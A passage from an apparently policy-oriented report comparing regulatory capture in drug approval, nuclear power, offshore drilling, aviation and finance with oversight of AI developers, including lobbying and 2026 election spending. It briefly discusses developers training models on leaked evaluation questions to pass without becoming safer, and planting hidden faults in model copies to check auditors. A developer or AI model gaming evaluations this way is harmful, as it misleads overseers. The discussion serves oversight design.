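The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few missing warnings could change them noticeably.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found the same pattern over a longer period and with more measures of safety. The paper suggests that a deadline cuts short the last stage of a review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage a drug's risks. If so, the FDA might be right to approve the drug but fail to tell doctors how to use it safely.

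Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the finding in *Time Enough for Safety*, writing that the 2012 study contained errors and omitted other factors that could explain the pattern. When they corrected the data and included those factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had an institutional interest in the result, but that does not make the criticism wrong.

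Later research has mostly supported a link between approvals near a deadline and later safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) examined 222 new treatments the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). However, treatments reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. Fast reviews are therefore not always careless, perhaps because officials can settle straightforward cases quickly. The greater danger may be difficult cases still unresolved as the deadline approaches.

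Regulators also rush when no law sets a deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of them, more than double the average for other months. In the American and European data, drugs approved in December or at the end of another month were associated with significantly more harmful side effects. The December drugs did not appear more complicated than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision.

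Cohen and colleagues think officials were trying to finish pending drug reviews before the new year. They suggest that officials under pressure tend to approve because others can count approvals immediately, while side effects may take years to appear. They estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. But they could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they do not claim that the rush did more harm than good.

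This is a reason to be wary of fixed review periods for AI, such as the voluntary 30-day window in the United States. The FDA can keep a drug off the market even after missing its review target, but an AI developer in a voluntary scheme can release its model when the time runs out, even if testers have not finished. The testers may then leave the hardest questions until last or never reach them. They should at least say publicly which tests they did not complete.

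Cohen and colleagues propose spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or giving some drugs from busy periods a second review before final approval. An AI overseer could similarly extend the review of a difficult model, or limit its release until a second team has checked the results. Either step would delay the developer, so the overseer would need clear criteria for when to take it.

### Carrying these results over to AI

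The Gujarat trial is the most useful of these studies for designing AI audits, because it changed the auditors' incentives and measured the effects. It is also a reason for caution about the outside auditors that AI companies promised to hire under a 2026 White House accord. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has much the same reason to be lenient as those in Gujarat did. The comparison is limited, though, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while frontier AI has a few developers and few people qualified to test their models.

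Random assignment is less effective when there are few auditors. If only three firms can audit a frontier model, a developer will soon deal with all of them and can try to build a relationship with each. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields like financial auditing, where it takes time to learn a client's books. A longer assignment would help an AI auditor understand the developer's systems, but the auditor could also become friendly with its staff.

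Central payment would still be possible. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditor and set the fee. The auditor would then no longer fear losing a client over a bad report, but might still hope for other work from the developer, so the public body would also need rules about consulting contracts and later jobs.

Repeat checks depend on having something definite to measure, such as a pollutant that two technicians can measure with the same equipment. Two AI testers may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, but a second team could still repeat the first team's tests on a saved copy of the same version, which would expose invented results and careless work. Surprise checks would require lasting access to the model, because a developer that must approve each visit will know when the checkers are coming.

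Paying auditors for accuracy is harder still, because nobody knows how many faults a model has. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that may help, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI overseer could have a specialist train a hidden fault into a copy of a model, then give the copy to the auditor. An auditor who missed many planted faults would deserve less trust. The method would work only for kinds of fault that the overseer knows how to create.

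Reputation is a weaker check on auditors when the harms they are meant to prevent are rare and severe. Duflo and colleagues note that having only a few auditors in a market can give each one more reason to protect its reputation, but they doubt this is enough without public oversight. In AI, a lenient auditor might approve dangerous models for years before one causes a disaster, and could meanwhile have a better reputation among developers than a strict competitor.

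Experiments on AI oversight are also difficult when the harms are rare. Suppose one review system lets a serious fault through in 15% of models and a better one in 5%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 140 models under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Industry produced only 87 notable models in 2025. If the rates were 3% and 1%, the trial would need more than 750 models under each system. Researchers will therefore have to study more frequent events, such as missed planted faults, disagreements between testers and minor incidents, which may not predict catastrophes.

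Overseers could rotate on a small scale. The US Commerce Department's testing centre and UK AISI could take turns leading the review of successive models, or both test the same one. Persistent differences in their findings might show that one of them was too lenient or had too few staff. But the bank study could draw on 15 years of examinations, and a few AI models would not give a reliable comparison. Alternating bank supervisors also examine roughly the same thing each time, whereas a developer changes its models between reviews.

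**Future jobs in industry** may be a more serious problem for AI testers than for SEC lawyers. SEC lawyers can join defence firms that have no direct stake in most of the cases they worked on. AI testers have fewer choices, because many of the best-paid jobs in their field are at the developers they test. Their position is closer to that of the patent examiners, especially while AI companies are hiring heavily. But a tester who finds a flaw that everyone else missed shows valuable skill, and a developer may want to hire them for its own safety team.

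An agency could publish testers' technical work so that they can build a reputation without pleasing a particular company. It could also compare how each tester treated the developer that later hired them with how they treated other developers, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners, although small numbers would make the results uncertain. A tester who is negotiating for a job with a developer should stop working on its models immediately.

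Honest testing will change what developers do only if they have something to lose from a bad result. The regulator in Gujarat could close a plant or cut off its electricity. An AI testing body without comparable powers would have to rely on publicity, large customers who refuse to buy an unsafe model, or another agency willing to act on its findings.

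## Case histories of regulators in nuclear power, oil, aviation and finance

Most of the evidence on how an agency's structure affects its work comes from histories of particular regulators, because nobody can assign whole agencies at random, as economists did with auditors for factories in Gujarat. Several American regulators have tried arrangements that governments are now considering for AI, such as combining safety oversight with promotion of the industry or letting a company's own employees check its work.

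### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the jobs of encouraging private nuclear power and regulating its safety, which soon conflicted. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it had too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

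The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress during the review that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. Six days before the ceremony, the commission approved construction by three to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before running the reactor. One commissioner in the majority admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue such a permit, but said that waiting might delay an important programme. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. This account comes from an official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work.

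Congressional staff advised against splitting the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead made the AEC publish its advisers' reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application.

Openness did not change the agency's priorities. In the 1960s the AEC moved money from research on the safety of existing reactor designs to developing new ones. Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling might fail, because about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the same break that had drained the reactor. The results were not conclusive, since the test equipment differed greatly from a real power plant, but the AEC tried to keep them quiet and even withheld them from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

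This was not clearly capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, since Congress had told the AEC to build up the industry. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, giving promotion to a new energy research agency and safety regulation to the NRC. Both critics and supporters of nuclear power wanted the split, and President Nixon hoped a separate agency would license plants faster.

The staff's outlook changed more slowly than the law. Geiger (2026) points out in *The transformation of the NRC* that four of the first five NRC commissioners had worked at the AEC. In March 1979, mechanical failures and operators' mistakes melted about half of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, although very little radiation escaped. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not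 put safety first. One sitting commissioner told the inquiry that the agency was still basically trying to nurture a growing industry.

The NRC became much stricter after the Three Mile Island accident. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that it stationed two inspectors at every plant and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission had made this easier, because the NRC had no duty to promote the industry, but it took the accident to bring the change about. Moving an AI testing centre out of a department that promotes American technology might likewise have little effect at first if the same people kept running it.

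### Was the NRC too cautious?

By the 1990s the utilities had the opposite complaint. A consulting firm they hired reported in 1994 that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41% of the plant employees it surveyed said the NRC had retaliated when they refused a request. In 1997 Congress's auditors faulted the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants. Both criticisms could be right, since an inspector can be strict about paperwork and still miss a serious problem.

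In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, a strong supporter of nuclear power, threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed its methods. The NRC said it was already working on a new approach, but his pressure helped to bring about the system it introduced in 2000, which graded each problem by its importance for safety. Both the industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that had criticised the AEC and the NRC for decades, praised the system.

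The NRC's caution seems to be only part of the reason America stopped building reactors. In Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, President Trump accused the agency of "throttling nuclear power development". Longstreth and colleagues agree that changing rules and long reviews raised costs. But the average wait for a construction permit had already risen from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970 under the AEC, as its caseload grew sixfold and its staff grew by only 50%. New orders stopped in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. A revival in the 2000s faded largely because of recession and cheap natural gas.

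The order required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and set deadlines for licensing. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, the first time a president had removed a sitting NRC commissioner. The agency lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff that year, according to Geiger. Three of the five current commissioners have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. They include the chairman, Ho Nieh, who has promised that the NRC "will not be an impediment to nuclear deployment". He also spent more than 20 years on the NRC's staff and is its first chairman to have served as a resident inspector, so his career does not show whether he will favour the industry.

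Several of the new rules reduce outside checks or speed them up:

- In spring 2026 the NRC changed its inspection criteria so that inspectors will document fewer problems of very low safety significance. It also asked for a plan to use regional inspectors in licensing, as Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports.
- In October it finalised a rule meant to complete most contested hearings in about a year. They had often taken several years (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)).
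- In November it announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts the AEC overrode in 1956, would concentrate on novel designs and significant safety issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

Much of this has support beyond the White House. In 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law directing the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. Longstreth and colleagues also want the advisory committee to stop reviewing routine applications. They are more worried about arbitrary deadlines and the NRC's visible independence. The White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules, so the agency can no longer publish early drafts for comment.

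Reviews have become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. The effect on safety will take much longer to see. If the reforms doubled each reactor's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the chance of a decade without one at any of the country's roughly 95 power reactors would fall only from 91% to 83%. An accident-free decade would therefore be very weak evidence that the changes were safe.

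### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), created in 1982 as part of the Interior Department, oversaw the safety of offshore drilling and also collected the government's income from it. Stopping a well for safety reasons could therefore cost the Treasury money. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and started an enormous oil spill.

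A presidential commission concluded that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the start, and that it lacked money, expertise and adequate rules (Safety+Health, *Blame to go around*). Honigsberg (2011) alleges in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* that MMS granted hundreds of exemptions from its regulations and let companies draft rules that suited them.

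Soon after the explosion, the Interior Department divided safety, leasing and revenue among separate offices. The commission's chairmen said this did not go far enough, because all the offices still reported to the same official (ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*). By October 2011 the department had moved revenue collection elsewhere and set up separate bureaus for leasing and safety.

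Reorganisation dealt with the conflict of interest but not the shortage of experts. The commission's co-chairman, Bob Graham, called the regulators "consistently outmatched", and the commission wanted the safety office to pay enough to attract first-rate technical people (KUNC, *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched*, 2011).

MMS already had a reputation for corruption before the explosion. In 2008 the department's inspector general found that staff in a Colorado office, which sold oil and gas that companies handed over as royalties, had accepted gifts from the industry. But the commission's chief counsel looked for ethical lapses that might have contributed to the blowout and found no evidence of any, according to a passage quoted by the blog Bud's Offshore Energy. The scandal is therefore poor evidence about why the well blew out.

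### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so Congress lets it delegate some of the work to manufacturers. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Under this system, some Boeing employees made certification decisions on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

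The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In the original version, a faulty reading from one sensor could trigger it repeatedly. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), based on an investigation by Democratic majority staff, blames Boeing's technical assumptions, its lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Good Morning America reported that the investigators found Boeing had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, which reduced the FAA's scrutiny of it. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken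 more than ten seconds to react to the fault in a simulator, when federal guidance assumed four. The law did not require Boeing to share this.

Delegation failed in at least one instance. According to Business Jet Traveler, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns within the company in 2016 but did not report them to the agency. But House investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request (Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020)). Hiring more government experts would not have helped there, because the FAA's experts had already done their job.

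The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, said the system was not broken but could improve. He had a reasonable case, because American airlines had gone a decade with almost no passenger deaths while flying planes that manufacturers had helped to certify.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and those employees may contact the agency directly. The law bars managers from interfering with their work and protects whistleblowers. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot. For critical new features, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates any approval.

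An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs. A month earlier, part of a 737 MAX fuselage had blown out in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. This was a manufacturing error, which a law about design approval could not be expected to prevent. The FAA had taken over the final check of each new MAX after the crashes. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of these checks in alternate weeks, so Boeing's checks can be compared with the FAA's, much as state bank supervisors can be compared with federal ones.

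AI developers currently decide for themselves which of a model's abilities are dangerous enough to need special attention, much as Boeing decided how to classify MCAS. If a government relies on developers' own safety staff, it should make that decision itself, and those staff need a way to report to the government without going through their managers.

### FINRA

Some financial regulators are private bodies that do not depend on taxpayers. For example, FINRA oversees stockbrokers, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit public companies. Both answer to the SEC.

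| | FINRA | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mainly the brokerages it oversees | Public companies and brokerages, but not audit firms |
| Size | $1.66 billion in operating revenue in 2025 | $362.1 million budget for 2026 |
| Who sits on the board | Representatives of brokerages and of the public, with the public members in the majority | Five members appointed by the SEC |
| The SEC's role | Reviews rules and fee changes, and inspects FINRA | Approves standards and the budget, and can remove board members |

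FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows that about 60% of its operating revenue comes from regulatory fees, which depend mostly on members' income, staff numbers and trading. Another 23% comes from services such as licensing exams, and the rest from contract work, much of it for other regulators. FINRA also collects fines, but according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, its operating budget assumes no income from them and staff pay does not depend on them. This removes one reason to punish firms unnecessarily.

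FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. In 2025 it carried out 970 routine examinations and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a particular concern. It barred 187 people from the industry, expelled one firm and ordered $17.1 million in compensation for customers.

Industry funding does not by itself make a regulator lenient. In 1990 Congress made the NRC collect at least 90% of its budget in fees, and the utilities paying those fees spent the following decade complaining that it was too strict. Whether companies can withhold the money matters more. Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public must belong to FINRA, so unlike the factories in Gujarat, a firm cannot take its fees to a more lenient competitor. FINRA also has thousands of members, whereas a similar body for six AI developers might lose a sixth of its income if one left.

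Critics have long doubted that brokers will police one another firmly. A 2009 review commissioned by FINRA found that FINRA staff had received credible warnings years earlier about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud and had not stopped it. The SEC, a public agency, had failed to act on similar warnings, so self-regulation was probably not the only problem. FINRA is also less open than a government agency, because the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it.

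More recently, FINRA's disciplinary cases fell by 22%, from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025 (InvestmentNews, *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, 2026). FINRA also returned $100 million of its 2025 fees to members, 17 months after announcing a fee increase (Barnes, *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*). It attributes the surplus to unexpectedly heavy trading and strong industry revenue. Its board, which includes members' representatives, chose to refund money it could have spent on more inspections, though the drop in cases may only mean that brokers behaved better.

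### The PCAOB and the KPMG leak

Before 2002, American audit firms largely reviewed one another's work. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms. Every year, the board examines a selection of audits from each of the largest firms. The firms are not supposed to know far in advance which audits it will choose.

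KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, was doing badly in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB inspector, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Two other PCAOB employees, Cynthia Holder and Jeffrey Wada, later leaked more plans while seeking jobs at KPMG, and Holder got one. KPMG staff used the information to recheck audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017 after someone inside KPMG reported it. Federal authorities charged six people in January 2018, and in 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC over the leak and over cheating by its staff on training exams.

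Congress arranged the PCAOB's funding so that audit firms could not influence it by paying, but the firms could still offer its inspectors jobs. Leaks would be at least as harmful in AI testing as in audit inspections. A developer that knew an overseer's secret test questions could train a model to answer them safely without making it safer in general. An overseer could limit the damage by giving each tester only part of a test and replacing the questions when someone leaves to work for a developer.

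The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it in 2025, but the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, then forced out its chair, Erica Williams, and invited candidates for every seat on the board (Ho, in *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*). The SEC also approved a 2026 budget for the board that is 9.4% smaller than the previous year's and cuts the chair's pay by 52%, to about $323,000 (Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026)).

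In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm Ernst & Young, to lead the PCAOB. The new agenda includes consulting audit firms more closely and avoiding "unnecessary inspection findings", according to Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’*. Some politicians say the appointments do not fit the board's duty to protect investors. It is too early to know whether inspections will become more lenient or only less fussy. A change of leadership at the SEC was enough to give the audit firms a friendlier board, without their controlling its money or choosing its members.

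### Successes get no inquiry

All these histories share a bias, because Congress and presidents order inquiries after disasters. Suppose 40 agencies both regulate an industry's safety and promote the industry, 10 only regulate safety, and one in ten of each kind has a disaster. Investigators would then study five disasters, four of them at agencies with both roles. The conflict of interest would look like the cause, even though both kinds of agency failed equally often. Investigators also know the outcome, so they notice an ignored warning that may not have stood out among hundreds of others at the time.

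The effect of one reform is also hard to isolate when several things change at once. American nuclear plants ran a little over 60% of the time in the 1980s and more than 90% by the early 2000s. The NRC had become stricter after Three Mile Island and then more selective about which problems to pursue. The utilities had also founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979 and had improved their maintenance and refuelling. Supporters of public regulation and supporters of self-regulation can therefore both claim credit for the improvement, and no presidential commission investigated which of them was right.

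## Interviews, document studies and polls on industry influence over AI policy

Most AI regulators are too new to have a history like the NRC's or the FAA's, so research on industry influence relies on interviews, news coverage and public records. These sources show fairly well what companies do to influence policy, but are much weaker evidence of whether those efforts succeed.

### What experts feared in early 2024

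For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They counted a policy as capture if it went against the public interest and industry influence had caused it. This definition is looser than Carpenter and Moss's because it can include cases where officials defer to technology executives simply out of admiration.

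The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it is to say what the public interest requires. Most did not think that US AI policy was already captured, but many worried that the industry's influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | Example |
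|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost America its lead over China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that depend on companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Legislators wanting to be associated with a famous chief executive |
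| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, promising to fund like-minded candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending NIST large numbers of comments |

The counts show which channels the experts thought of, but not which ones change policy. Wei and colleagues also showed the interviewees a list of channels, which may have prompted some answers.

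Companies can set the agenda without making any false claims. One interviewee said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with an army that produces all the statistics. Others expected companies' voluntary safety policies to become the starting point for regulation. California's SB 53 fits that prediction, since it requires safety frameworks and some developers already had them, but legislators may have copied the practice because they thought it was sensible.

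Other parts of the study are now out of date. One expert thought developers were not trying to use regulation against competitors because their products were not yet commercially successful. OpenAI and Anthropic are now each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). No interviewee thought companies were trying to change which level of government regulates them, but a large political network now campaigns for a national law that would override state rules. Donations came up as important in only four interviews but have since grown enormously.

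Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and civil society, and non-industry funding for academics and auditors. They also wanted outside groups to have a say before officials draft a law, because early discussions determine which problems it addresses. They recommended training government ethics offices on AI companies so that staff could recognise conflicts of interest. Most interviewees doubted that transparency rules would be enough, and many saw no targeted remedy for officials coming to share the industry's outlook.

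### A hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of influence in 100 news articles. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences and exaggerating what a technology can do. Two researchers read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they found. They chose the same ones for 21 articles, agreed on some but not all for 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on for that article, which left 249 instances.

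A team can settle its differences through discussion, but another team might still choose different labels. Because initial agreement was so low, the total of 249 is best treated as a rough figure.

The most common mechanisms involved shaping public debate, and breaking existing laws or interpreting them in disputed ways. Companies and officials most often justified their positions by claiming that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or by complaining about red tape (15 articles). Some of this conduct would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because a company that infringes copyright, for example, may be breaking the law without influencing any regulator.

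The choice of articles also affected the results. The researchers took 25 articles at random from a collection they had assembled and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Neither figure measures how much lobbying takes place, because the press seldom learns of private meetings or reports routine ones.

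Even perfect coverage would show only that companies tried to influence policy. If lobbyists oppose 20 bills and 18 fail, the lobbying might have had no effect, because nine in ten bills might fail anyway. Measuring the effect requires a comparison with similar bills that nobody lobbied against. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results do not show any effect on regulation, but they still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than a count of mechanisms can support.

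### Do companies flood regulators with information?

When a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can submit comments, which become part of the public record. Critics worry that companies use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the results against hand-labelled comments.

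Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence in their public comments than other commenters did in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study therefore found little support for the idea that companies can capture a regulator through the information in public comments alone.

The result is reassuring only about this channel. The researchers left out reports attached to comments, which a company might use to supply its own research. Counting sources also does not measure their quality or show whether officials used them. A company that can explain its views in a private meeting may not need a well-referenced letter. Tran and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Love of 854 federal rules on all subjects, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with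 no change to the binding text.

### Lobbying

US federal law requires companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years. These figures come from the *Financial Times*, as reported by the Norwegian technology site Digi.no in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

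The increase continued over the summer. The watchdog group POGO reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in that quarter, the most of any large technology company.

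POGO's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million on lobbying in the second quarter, but the company figures in Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, add up to $4.4 million. POGO may also have counted payments to outside lobbying firms.

The disclosures also show little about what companies wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, but companies need not disclose whether they asked for stricter or weaker rules. Some of this money is spent on goals other than safety policy, such as winning a military contract, though such a contract may later make officials reluctant to act against the developer.

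### Spending on the 2026 elections

Developers and their investors have put far more money into elections. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the November 2026 midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to groups that do not have to name their donors. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

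Leading the Future and Public First are rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules in place of state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic announced $20 million for a related nonprofit that opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal protections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from using the company's donations on elections.

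The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Both networks then became cautious. By Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that these groups can claim high success rates because they also support many candidates who are almost certain to win.

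The money may have influenced legislators even where it did poorly at the polls. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and that decision would not show up in election results. But some candidates have campaigned against the spending. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, criticised AI super PACs during his campaign for the state senate and won. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

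The spending on Bores shows that both sides of the debate over AI regulation have money, contrary to what an advocate for stricter rules told POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But a developer is a major source of funding for the stricter side too, so money on both sides does not make the contest representative of the public. Neither network has much reason to support a rule that every developer dislikes.

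### Industry's part in the EU code of practice

Companies have had direct access to the people writing the rules in Brussels. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry.

The code of practice for general-purpose models went through several drafts between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Independent experts led the work, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional.

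Industry pressure is a plausible explanation, but the Commission also had its own reason to compromise, because a voluntary code that no major developer signed would have been of little use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the final text, but it did not satisfy the whole industry. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, critics would still need to trace particular deletions to companies' requests.

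### Do large developers want regulation or oppose it?

Critics accuse large developers both of seeking rules that would shut out smaller rivals and of trying to avoid rules altogether. Companies' positions on particular proposals help test these claims.

| Proposal | Positions developers took | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| US agency to license powerful models (Senate hearing, 2023) | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed it, but wanted to spare small companies | Some support for the first claim |
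| EU AI Act (negotiations in 2023) | Mistral, a French developer, and others sought exemptions or narrower definitions | Avoiding rules |
| California's SB 1047, safety duties for models costing over $100 million to train (2024, vetoed) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Mostly avoiding rules |
| Ten-year federal freeze on state AI laws (2025, rejected by the Senate) | Anthropic's chief executive opposed it; OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws | Companies divided |
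| California's SB 53 (2025, enacted) | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or EU arrangements to count instead | Companies divided |

The second claim fits more of this record. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have applied only to very expensive models, and Anthropic supported SB 53 even though it is easier on smaller companies. These bills therefore give little support to Metcalf's warning that safety rules are especially prone to capture. However, a proper test of that warning would require a kind of licensing law that Congress has never come close to passing.

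A weaker version of the first claim is harder to dismiss. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that competitors must bear the same cost. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits that motive, but it equally fits a sincere belief that the rules make AI safer. A better test would be whether a company supports a rule that burdens it more than it burdens its rivals, such as inspections of internal models when its own are the most advanced.

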